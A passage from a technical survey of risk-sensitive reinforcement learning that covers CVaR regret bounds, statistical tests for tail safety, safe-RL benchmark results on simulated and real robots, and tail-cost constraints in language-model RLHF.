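Regret bounds deal with exploration directly. These results concern returns, so the tail consists of the lowest returns. After $K$ episodes, regret is the sum of the differences between the best policy's CVaR and the CVaR of the policy used in each episode. If regret grows more slowly than $K$, the average difference goes to zero.

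Bastani, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first such bounds for CVaR. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, regret is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{S^3AHK},$$

ignoring logarithms. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, reduced this to $\frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{SAK}$ for returns between 0 and 1. They also proved that no algorithm can do better than order $\sqrt{SAK/\alpha}$ on every problem.

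Dividing regret by $K$ gives the average shortfall, so one can work out how many episodes bring it down to 0.1. With 100 states, 4 actions and 50 steps, and with all constants and logarithms left out, the numbers are:

| Bound | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.01$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | 400,000 | 4 million |
| Upper bound, Wang, Kallus and Sun | 4 million | 400 million |
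| Upper bound, Bastani and colleagues | 2 trillion | 200 trillion |

The numbers illustrate how the bounds scale and are not predictions of training time. When $\alpha$ is ten times smaller, the hardest problems require at least ten times as many episodes, because only a share $\alpha$ of the episodes carries information about the tail. The general upper bounds grow a hundredfold, because the error in the average excess is divided by $\alpha$ and the number of episodes grows with the square of $1/\alpha$.

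The gap between ten and a hundred comes from the threshold. At the right threshold, at most a share $\alpha$ of episodes has any excess, which keeps the variance low, but a slightly wrong threshold can give many more episodes an excess if many of them have the same return. Wang, Kallus and Sun close the gap by assuming that returns are continuous, which isn't true when returns count steps. *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (2026) addresses this case for the leading term of the bound, which dominates once there are enough episodes.

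Regret bounds also limit a final policy's expected gap from the optimum if the designer picks one of the $K$ policies at random and keeps it, because that expected gap equals the average gap of the $K$ policies. Picking a new policy before every episode instead creates a mixture, whose CVaR can be worse than the average CVaR of the $K$ policies, as in the two-action example.

Learning can be unsafe even when regret is small, because algorithms of this kind are optimistic. They give a rarely tried action the highest value the data allow, and so they try it. This is an efficient way to learn but dangerous for a physical robot. The bounds discussed here also apply to maximising CVaR, with no separate budget for cost. *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* covers nested measures, so its results do not limit the tail of the episode's total.

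### From tables to networks

All the regret bounds above grow with the number of states, so they are useless as written for a robot with a camera, which almost never sees the same image twice. The reduction by Wang and colleagues (2024) helps in some cases because it carries over results from ordinary reinforcement learning, including bounds for environments where observations are complex but a small hidden state determines what the agent can control. We usually don't know whether a real environment has this structure.

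*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* has the closest result for constrained problems. It allows a neural-network policy, but it limits the tail of cost at individual steps rather than over a whole episode. Kim and colleagues leave extending their theorem beyond the tabular setting to future work. None of these results guarantees that training a neural network under a CVaR limit on episodic cost will produce the best policy, or even one that meets the limit.

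| Result | Setting | Guarantee | What fails for a large neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mannor and Tsitsiklis | Finite problem, known probabilities | No fast exact method for every mean-variance problem, unless P = NP | Nothing, since larger problems include the hard small ones |
| Huang and colleagues | Nested risk, one parameter per state and action | Gradient descent ends within a gap that can grow as $1/\alpha$ | Parameters affect many states at once, and poor coverage makes the bound huge |
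| Chow and colleagues | CVaR limit on total cost, finite states, smooth policy | Convergence to a local optimum | Step sizes rarely meet the conditions, and the optimum may be poor |
| Vijayan and Prashanth | Smooth risk measures of total return | Rate of approach to a stationary point | The point may be far from the best policy |
| Yu and Ying | Risk of each step given the last, table of parameters | Convergence to the best policy | The table is too large, and the objective can miss the episodic tail |
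| Kim and colleagues | Spectral limits on total cost, finite enlarged state | Convergence to the best policy within the limits | The enlarged state is not finite, and networks only approximate the updates |
| *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* | Tail limits on single steps, flexible policy class | Small gap between the constrained problem and its penalty version | The network's approximation error is unknown, and PPO may not solve the inner problem |
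| Lin and colleagues | Finite safe set, connected under every policy | Convergence of Q-learning | Some policies never leave part of the safe set |
| Bastani and colleagues; Wang, Kallus and Sun | CVaR of total return, finite states | Average shortfall goes to zero | The bound grows with the number of states, and exploration is optimistic |
| Achiam and colleagues | Limit on mean cost, trust region | Bounded excess after each update | At common settings the bound exceeds the largest possible cost |

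## Testing the worst episodes of a trained policy

No proof shows that a neural network trained under a limit on episodic CVaR will meet that limit, so the designer has to measure the finished policy's CVaR. The costs logged during training are a poor substitute, because the policy was still changing and exploring when it incurred them.

### A test procedure

Tetteh and Fleming put every final policy in their main comparisons through the same test. With small additions, it suits any task that runs in a simulator:

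1. Freeze the policy, and choose actions as the deployed system will. Tetteh and Fleming always took the policy's mean action. If the deployed system will pick actions at random, the test should too, because an occasional odd action may cause the worst episodes.
2. Run fresh episodes whose starting conditions played no part in training or in choosing the policy. Tetteh and Fleming ran 100 per policy and reset episode $i$ with random seed $1000+i$, which gives competing policies the same starting conditions.
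3. Add up reward and cost without discounting until the episode ends or reaches its time limit.
4. Report mean return, mean cost, CVaR, the share of episodes within budget and the mean return of those episodes.
5. Repeat this for several training runs with different random seeds, and report each run separately.

Leaving out any of these figures can make a bad policy look good. In one run, a robot in an arena with two hazards stayed within its cost budget of 25 in 94 of 100 episodes. Its $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ was 116, so the six unsafe episodes must have had a mean cost of at least 177. The safe episodes had a mean return of −0.4, so the robot achieved nothing even in these.

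Averaging over training runs can also hide failures, which matters because an operator will deploy a single policy. On Hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed limit, PPO-Lagrangian (PPO with an adjustable penalty on mean cost) had an average CVaR of 18 over three runs, but at least one of the three policies had a CVaR above 25.

### How many episodes a violation rate needs

Suppose that $n$ independent episodes all stay within budget. If the true violation rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%, the chance at $p = 0.02$ must be at most 5%:

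$$0.98^n \leq 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.98} = 148.3 .$$

The test therefore takes 149 episodes without a violation. For small rates, the number is about $3/p$.

| Violation rate to rule out | Episodes needed, all within budget |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| one in a million | about 3 million |

Three million episodes take nearly six years at one episode a minute. A simulator can run them faster, but the result then holds only for the simulator.

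Requiring no violations also rejects many acceptable policies. A policy with a true violation rate of 1% has only a 22% chance of completing 149 episodes without one. The designer can allow for some violations by running more episodes. One violation in 236 episodes still shows a rate below 2%, and ten in 1,000 give an upper bound of about 1.7%. The designer has to fix the number of episodes in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks good makes it easier for an unsafe policy to pass.

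The same calculation applies to training runs. If three runs all produce tail-safe policies, up to 63% of future runs could still produce unsafe ones. Showing that at least 90% of runs are safe takes 29 successes in a row.

Using the test episodes to choose the best of several policies invalidates the test. If ten policies each have a violation rate of 2%, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them completes 149 episodes without a violation. The designer should use one set of episodes to choose a policy and another to test it.

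### Confidence bounds for CVaR

A test of 100 episodes has only ten in the worst tenth, and the estimate from those ten is too low on average. For the 90/10 policy, a sample with seven bad episodes gives 70, while a sample with thirteen gives 100. The average estimate over all samples is 88, although the true $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ is 100. The policy that costs 10,000 in one episode out of 4,000 and nothing otherwise has a true $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ of 25, but 97.5% of samples give an estimate of zero.

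An upper confidence bound on CVaR needs a maximum possible cost $M$, because otherwise a single unseen episode could be arbitrarily bad. One method uses the fact that, with confidence $1-\delta$, the sample understates the share of episodes above any cost level by at most

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

To get an upper bound on CVaR, one moves a share $\epsilon$ of the test episodes to the maximum cost $M$ and recalculates CVaR. With 100 episodes and 95% confidence, $\epsilon$ is 0.122. This is more than 0.1, the share of episodes that $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ averages, so the bound is $M$ regardless of the costs observed in the test.

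In *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (2019), Thomas and Learned-Miller derived bounds on conditional value at risk (CVaR) that were usually much tighter in their experiments than an earlier bound by Brown. In *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (2020), Thomas corrected the paper's definition of CVaR, which had been misprinted as an average of the lowest costs instead of the highest.

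For policies that rarely incur any cost, the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives a simpler bound. Any threshold $\eta$ gives a value at least as high as CVaR, so one can fix $\eta$ before the test and bound the average excess. If no episode exceeds $\eta$ and the test rules out a rate above $p$, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \leq \eta + \frac{(M-\eta)\,p}{\alpha}.$$

With $M = 1{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0$, it takes 1,197 episodes without any cost to show that CVaR is at most 25. If small costs are normal, the designer could set $\eta = 10$, and showing the same bound would then take 1,976 episodes, none with a cost above 10.

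*Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) extends CVaR bounds to samples from a different distribution, such as a simplified model, when its distance from the real distribution can be bounded. Small differences can have a large effect. If the real share of episodes above some cost level can be one percentage point higher than in the simulator, the real $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ can be $0.01 \times 1{,}000/0.1 = 100$ higher.

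### High-confidence policy improvement

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, make the separate test part of the learning algorithm. The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded episodes from older policies to search for one candidate policy, then tests it once on the remaining episodes. If the test shows, with confidence $1-\delta$, that the candidate's mean return is above a chosen minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found" and the old policy stays in place.

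Since the candidate did not generate the recorded episodes, the algorithm corrects their returns by importance sampling. The weights become extreme in long episodes. If the candidate is 1% more likely than the old policy to take each of 1,000 recorded actions, the weight is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. With a simulator, the designer can run the candidate directly and does not need the weights.

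Thomas and colleagues compared three ways of calculating the bound. A concentration inequality makes no false assumptions, but it needed 900 episodes to produce an improvement on Mountain Car, a standard control task. A t-test assumes that the sample average is normally distributed and needs fewer episodes. The bootstrap, which recalculates the average on 2,000 random resamples of the data, could guarantee improvements with as few as 50 episodes. Even so, the algorithm wrongly approved a policy in less than 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car, where the allowed rate was 5%.

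The two methods that need less data are dangerous to use when harm is rare. If all 100 test episodes have zero cost, the sample has no variation, and both methods give an upper bound of zero. The policy with one disaster in 4,000 episodes would pass such a test 97.5% of the time. Thomas and colleagues needed a lower bound on return, for which a few very large values tend to make the t-test too cautious. A safety test needs an upper bound on cost, which is too optimistic when the sample misses the large values.

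Their test also concerns the mean. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) likewise uses a t-test to check that expected cost is below its limit before releasing a policy. The 90/10 policy could pass both tests. To protect the tail, the designer can use the same procedure to test the violation rate or the average excess over a fixed threshold. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) also splits the data to decide whether to replace a baseline policy, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies a held-out safety test to language models.

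Repeating the procedure weakens the guarantee. The original paper stated that the chance of ever approving a bad policy over $k$ rounds is at most $2\delta$. In *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (2017), Thomas corrected this to $k\delta$. At $\delta = 0.05$, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds.

### What the standard benchmark reports

Many of the results in this field use the *Safety-Gymnasium* benchmark (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). In its navigation tasks, robots must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazard zones, pillars, fragile vases and moving obstacles called gremlins. Its velocity tasks impose speed limits.

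Ji and colleagues tested 16 algorithms and published mean return and mean cost. Compared with ordinary PPO, PPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of 25 cut cost by 98% and reward by 45% on the velocity tasks. Results varied much more on the navigation tasks, which are more random.

Cost also depends on how the algorithm is implemented. On a task where a car presses buttons, Ji and colleagues' version of the algorithm FOCOPS had a mean cost of 1.21 times the limit, while the original code had a mean cost of 6.02 times the limit. A cost figure therefore applies to a particular set of trained policies, and another implementation of the same algorithm may do much better or worse.

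### The tails of five standard algorithms

Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail of the cost distribution, which the benchmark leaves out. They tested five algorithms that limit mean cost on three navigation tasks, with up to 1,000 steps per episode and a cost budget of 25. "Lag" in the algorithms' names is short for Lagrangian. PointGoal2 is a harder version of PointGoal1, and in PointButton1 the robot presses buttons among moving obstacles.

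| Task | Algorithm | Runs | Return | Mean cost | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ | CVaR / budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lag | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lag | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lag | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lag | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
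| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lag | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lag | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

The tail costs are 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget, but only CPO keeps its mean cost within the budget. The other eight rows exceed it on average too, so a standard evaluation would have rejected them. Ji and colleagues reported a mean cost of about 23 for TRPO-Lag on PointGoal1, half of what Tetteh and Fleming found, which suggests that better training could have reduced at least some of these tails.

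A clearer example comes from their later tests on PointPush1, where a robot has to push a box. One method had a mean cost of 20, which is within budget, but a CVaR of 204, so almost all of the cost came from the worst tenth of episodes.

### Four stricter kinds of constraint

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four ways of tightening the limit, in 38 training runs:

- **Feasibility gating (13 runs).** A critic predicts whether a violation lies ahead. In one version, the policy maximises return where the prediction is safe and reduces danger elsewhere.
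- **Budget as state (4 runs).** The policy observes its remaining budget, as in Sauté RL.
- **Tail-driven multiplier (12 runs).** The penalty still applies to mean cost, but its weight follows the tail of recent training episodes.
- **Quantile critic (9 runs).** The policy pays for the predicted tail of future cost in each state.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalty grew, return fell towards zero, but $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ stayed above about 130 on PointGoal1, where it often rose, and between 200 and 420 on PointButton1.

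PointGoal1 has only static obstacles, so a robot that starts outside them and never moves incurs no cost. A policy that meets the tail limit, though with no return, should therefore exist, but none of the methods found it. The training setup may be part of the reason. Each configuration had a single seed, and the tail-driven multiplier used only the last ten episodes, so its "worst tenth" was a single episode. Only 17 policies, one of them trained without a constraint, went through the standard test.

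### OQ-SAC

Tetteh and Fleming next built a controller called OQ-SAC (optimistic quantile-CVaR SAC). It adapts ORAC, the algorithm from *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, which is meant to keep cautious agents from avoiding places they have barely explored.

OQ-SAC trains three reward critics and three cost critics. Where the critics disagree, the agent collects data using a reward estimate above their average and a cost estimate below it, and shifts its action slightly in the direction that improves these estimates. The final policy does not use these optimistic estimates. Its training penalises the average of the four highest of 16 predicted cost quantiles, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0.25$. The penalty weight $\lambda$ is fixed for each task.

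The table compares it with two baselines on four speed-limit tasks and four navigation tasks. Most entries average three training runs.

| Task | OQ-SAC: return | CVaR | SAC-Lag: return | CVaR | PPO-Lag: return | CVaR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 | 3,146 | 581 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 | 517 | 18 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 | 171 | 15 |
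| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 | 551 | 54 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 | 5.5 | 297 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 | 7.0 | 242 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 | 468 | −0.3 | 331 | 4.0 | 419 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 | 0.6 | 396 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe on every seed for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. On Walker2d, four of its five seeds were safe and the fifth had a CVaR of 28.3. No method was tail-safe on any navigation task.

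The CVaR penalty was not necessary for these successes. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, Tetteh and Fleming also trained a version that penalised only mean cost, and it was tail-safe on every seed. Its return on Hopper was 1,246, against 877 for the full method. A version without optimistic exploration was also tail-safe on both tasks. In single-seed tests, so was SAC-Lag with a stricter limit on mean cost, set at 10 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Hopper. WCSAC with a Gaussian critic was tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Ant but not on the other two tasks.

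A strong penalty on any violation may be enough to explain this. On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC's $\lambda$ was 25, so each step over the speed limit incurred a penalty of 25 points, while an average step earned about 3. Its mean cost was at most 2.4 on all four speed tasks. Any policy with a mean cost below 2.5 has a $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ below 25, so an algorithm can solve these tasks by almost eliminating cost. They give little evidence about whether an algorithm can control the tail when some cost is unavoidable.

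### When training can control the tail

Tetteh and Fleming's explanation is that tail control depends on how often a policy has episodes that are both safe and high in return. In tests of 200 episodes per policy, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in 100% of episodes on HalfCheetah and 99.5% on Walker2d, with median returns of over 2,900 in those episodes. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had a high return, but they made up only 7% of all episodes.

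This partly restates the result. A policy whose CVaR is within budget must be safe in at least nine episodes out of ten, so a tail-safe policy with a high return will normally have many safe, high-return episodes. Predicting whether a task is controllable would require measuring, before training under the limit, how often such episodes occur.

Tetteh and Fleming also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one training seed per setting and $\lambda$ fixed at 0.06:

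| Hazards | Return | Safe episodes | Return in safe episodes | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

With one hazard, the policy was not tail-safe, even though 90% of episodes were safe and had a full return. The fixed penalty may have been too weak. Ignoring discounting, a cost of 177 at $\lambda = 0.06$ subtracts only 11 points, so an episode with a return of 27 still scores above zero after the penalty. With one hazard, the CVaR was close enough to the budget that a somewhat larger $\lambda$ might have made the policy tail-safe.

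The main study has the same kind of ambiguity. All of the speed tasks had a tail-safe policy and none of the navigation tasks did, but the two groups differ in several ways, including how much the layout varies, how directly the robot controls its cost, and the size of $\lambda$. With three seeds and ten tail episodes per estimate, small differences between methods mean little. A CVaR of 400 against a budget of 25 is too large to be sampling error, so the navigation failures are real for these policies, though they might not persist with other training settings.

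### ORAC's results on navigation

ORAC had more success on modified versions of two of these tasks. Training lasted five million steps instead of one million, and each of the ten seeds had 100 test episodes. Episodes were shortened to 400 steps with a budget of 10, which is the same budget per step as 25 over 1,000 steps. The simulator's time steps were also longer. WCSAC and ORAC were trained with $\alpha = 0.25$ here.

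| Method | PointGoal1: return | Mean cost | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.25}$ | PointButton1: return | Mean cost | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.25}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC-Lag | 35.1 | 15.5 | 31.0 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 36.1 |
| WCSAC | 32.1 | 3.9 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 11.4 |
| ORAC | 32.8 | 3.9 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 12.7 |

On PointGoal1, ORAC met the limit and kept 93% of SAC-Lag's return. On PointButton1, it exceeded the limit by about a quarter. With the looser setting of $\alpha = 0.5$, it met the limit on both tasks.

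ORAC would probably fail even on PointGoal1 by Tetteh and Fleming's standard of $\alpha = 0.1$. The worst tenth of episodes cannot have a lower average cost than the worst quarter, so ORAC's $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ was at least 10 and could be as high as 25. Even 25 would be only 2.5 times the budget, well below the smallest ratio in Tetteh and Fleming's comparison, which was 4.4. WCSAC did nearly as well without optimistic exploration, so longer training and the changes to the tasks are more likely explanations for the shorter tail than ORAC's exploration method. These results are good evidence that a long tail is not inevitable in navigation.

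Optimistic exploration helped more in a version of the Guarded Maze. The short route cost 2, or 20 if a hidden guard was present, and the long route always cost 4. With a guard in 10% of episodes, a budget of 5 and $\alpha = 0.05$, ORAC found the long route in eight of ten training runs and WCSAC in three. When WCSAC failed, it took neither route.

The third test was CityLearn, a simulator in which an agent manages a building's energy use through random power cuts. ORAC and WCSAC both met a limit of 720 on $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}$, with values of 703 and 700, so tail control also worked outside robot tasks with speed limits. The tail was short, since ORAC's average cost over its worst 5% of episodes was only 12% higher than its average over all episodes.

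### A test on a real robot

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents VIA, a method that trains a robot under a CVaR limit and then examines how sensor errors could change its actions. For each state on a recorded path, a verification program called POLAR calculates bounds on the actions the network could choose if each sensor reading were off by up to 0.01. A simulation then tries nine actions from that range and checks whether any leads to a collision during the next control step. The safety rate is the share of states where none of the nine does.

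| Method | Success | Collisions | Mean cost | Safety rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 64.0% | 36.0% | 3.52 | 94.3% |
| RCPO, limit on mean cost | 90.0% | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| WCSAC | 88.0% | 12.0% | 1.79 | 95.6% |
| CVaR-CPO | 76.0% | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1% |
| VIA | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |

RCPO had the lowest mean cost, but VIA had fewer collisions and a higher safety rate. Part of the discrepancy comes from how cost is defined. A robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step spent within half a metre of an obstacle, and a collision ends the episode, so a robot that crashes quickly has a low cost. SAC-Lagrangian collided in more than a third of episodes, yet its mean cost was 3.52, below the budget of 10. Applying a tail measure to this cost cannot correct for the low weight it gives to collisions.

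He et al. do not report episodic CVaR. VIA's mean cost of 1.52 implies only that its $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ is at most 15.2, so it is unclear whether VIA met its own limit of 10. VIA also adjusts its multiplier using the estimated VaR plus the mean cost, which can be far below CVaR. For the 90/10 policy, this sum can be as low as 10, while the CVaR is 100. The simulated tests used ten fixed pairs of start and goal positions and five training seeds. Even after 50 independent runs without a collision, the collision rate could still be as high as 5.8%.

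The 500 trials on a physical robot are stronger evidence because there were so many of them. VIA reached its goal in 90% and collided in 8%. If the trials were independent, the 95% upper bound on the collision rate is about 10%. The safety rate was 99.2%, close to the 99.1% in simulation, although collisions were almost five times as frequent as in simulation. The verification covers small sensor errors over a single control step, so it can miss motor delays and mistakes that build up over several steps.

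## Applying tail limits to language model training

A chatbot can be harmless on average and still give a few users dangerous advice, so the reasons for limiting the tail of cost apply to language models as well as robots. Here the language model is the policy. In most of this work, an episode is one prompt and one response, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the cost is assigned once, at the end. Instead of a simulator, a second neural network trained on human judgements supplies the cost by estimating how harmful the response is.

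### Bad prompts and bad luck

Adding a token to a text involves no chance, so costs vary for only two reasons: different prompts arrive, and the model samples its responses at random. This gives two ways to define the tail. One pools all episodes, and the other takes the tail of responses to each prompt $x$ and then averages over prompts:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(C(x,y)\big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(C(x,y)\mid x\big)\big],$$

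where $y$ is the response. Prompts play the same role as starting states, so the per-prompt average can understate the pooled tail, as with the robot that sometimes starts in a corridor. If one prompt in ten is malicious and always gets a response that costs 100, while all other responses cost nothing, the pooled CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 100 and the per-prompt version is 10. If instead every prompt has a 10% chance of such a response, both are 100.

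The pooled figure depends on who uses the model. If only one prompt in 1,000 is malicious, the figure falls to 1, although the model answers malicious prompts exactly as before. The per-prompt figure matters when users can resend a prompt. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response, sending it 100 times has a 63% chance of producing at least one. Tests that always pick the most likely next token cannot detect this risk, because the model then gives only one response to each prompt.

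### Safe RLHF limits the average

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from a model trained to imitate good responses. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns a score $r$ such that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$. A two-point lead corresponds to an 88% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response. Policy search then trains the model to raise its score, with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, called the reference.

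A single score mixes helpfulness with harmlessness. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected separate comparisons for each, then trained a reward model on helpfulness and a cost model on harmlessness. Annotators also labeled each response safe or unsafe using 14 categories of harm. The cost model's training loss includes these labels, which push the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

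Dai and colleagues first write the constraint as $C(x,y) \leq 0$ for every prompt and response. They then replace it with a limit on expected cost, because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that every possible response is safe. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) relaxes the same constraint for the same reason. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit.

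Dai and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters for three rounds, adding new adversarial prompts from the second round on. The share of responses that human annotators marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The researchers also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, but none balanced the two goals as well as the adjustable multiplier.

A limit on mean cost is weaker in language model training than in robotics, because a cost model can give negative scores, which lets very safe responses offset harmful ones. If safe responses score −5 and harmful ones score 30, a mean of at most 0 allows up to 14% of responses to be harmful. If the safe responses' score falls to −8, perhaps because refusals become more polite, the allowed share rises to 21%.

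A simple remedy is to count negative scores as zero. If the average of $(C)_+$ is at most $\alpha d$, then CVaR is at most $d$ for any budget $d \geq 0$, by the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with a threshold of 0. This constraint is stricter than necessary, but it needs no new algorithm.

Researchers still use limits on mean cost. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) apply this limit without retraining the model. In one version, the model samples several responses and returns the one with the highest reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. They use a small set of prompts to choose $\lambda$ so that expected cost meets the budget.

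### More confidence about the same average

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* presents HC-RLHF, which adds a held-out safety test to Safe RLHF. To make passing likely, training requires the mean cost plus $K$ standard deviations to stay within the limit, with

$$K = \frac{4\,t_B}{\sqrt{B}} + \frac{2\,t_n}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

Here $B$ is the batch size, $n$ is the number of test prompts, and each $t$ is a constant from the t-test, about 1.3 for 90% confidence. With a batch size of 64 and 4,000 test prompts, $K$ would be about 0.7.

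This resembles Canary's constraint, but Canary's multiple of the standard deviation depends only on $\alpha$. In HC-RLHF, $K$ accounts for uncertainty about the mean and goes to zero as $B$ and $n$ grow. With 4,000 test prompts, the final test passes any model whose measured mean is at least 0.02 standard deviations below the limit, regardless of its tail.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never returned a model with a mean cost above the limit. If the trials were independent, the failure rate is below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the method's guaranteed maximum of 10%. In another experiment, with one trial at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest.

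The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. An attacker who finds a prompt that works will send it repeatedly, which changes the mean even though the model stays the same.

### Training on the worst responses in each batch

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, include the tail in the training objective. Each update samples a batch of prompts, generates one response to each, and trains with PPO on the responses that earn the lowest rewards. As in Greenberg and colleagues' CeSoR, training starts with the whole batch and gradually narrows to the lowest-reward share $\alpha$ of responses.

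With one response per prompt, the lowest rewards come mostly from the hardest prompts, so the method works on the tail of rewards pooled across prompts. Unlike the exact CVaR gradient, it treats the selected responses as an ordinary batch. To reduce the risk that the tail contains nothing to learn from, Chaudhary and colleagues start with a model already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text.

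In the first task, the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 had to complete film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative prompts, its average sentiment score was −2.47 after imitation alone, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse RLHF. The last two figures had standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51 over three training runs, so the difference between them is uncertain. The evidence from two toxicity tasks is stronger. On a scale where higher means less toxic, risk-averse RLHF scored 2.06 on one task and 2.83 on the other, compared with 1.69 and 2.56 for ordinary RLHF, with standard deviations below 0.1. Risk-averse RLHF also did better on film reviews in a single run with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

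These scores are averages over the worst prompts, which is different from the CVaR of the model's outputs. A model that responded well to hostile prompts and occasionally very badly to mild ones would still score well. There was also no budget to meet.

Chaudhary and colleagues report that their model also beat ordinary RLHF on average over all prompts. Training on the tail should not produce a higher average than fully optimising the average. Either ordinary RLHF had not reached its best policy, or the risk-averse model had moved further from the reference model, which would fit its slightly higher perplexity (it predicted ordinary positive text a little less well). Some of the gain on the worst prompts may have the same cause.

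### Comparing whole distributions

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which uses first-order stochastic dominance to include the tail of the cost distribution in the constraint. A policy's costs are stochastically smaller than the reference's if, when both sets of costs are sorted from lowest to highest, the policy's cost is no higher than the reference's at every position $u$. The policy is then at least as safe as the reference under every spectral risk measure, because each such measure is a weighted average of the costs at these positions.

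Full dominance is a demanding condition, so RAD requires a minimum amount of improvement instead. With weights $\phi(u)$, it adds up the gaps at the positions where the new policy $\pi$ is better:

$$I_\phi = \int_0^1 \phi(u)\,\big(F_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-1}(u) - F_\pi^{-1}(u)\big)_+\,du \;\geq\; \kappa .$$

Let $W_\phi$ be the same sum over the positions where $\pi$ is worse. The corresponding spectral risk is then exactly

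$$\rho_\phi(\pi) = \rho_\phi(\mathrm{ref}) - I_\phi + W_\phi .$$

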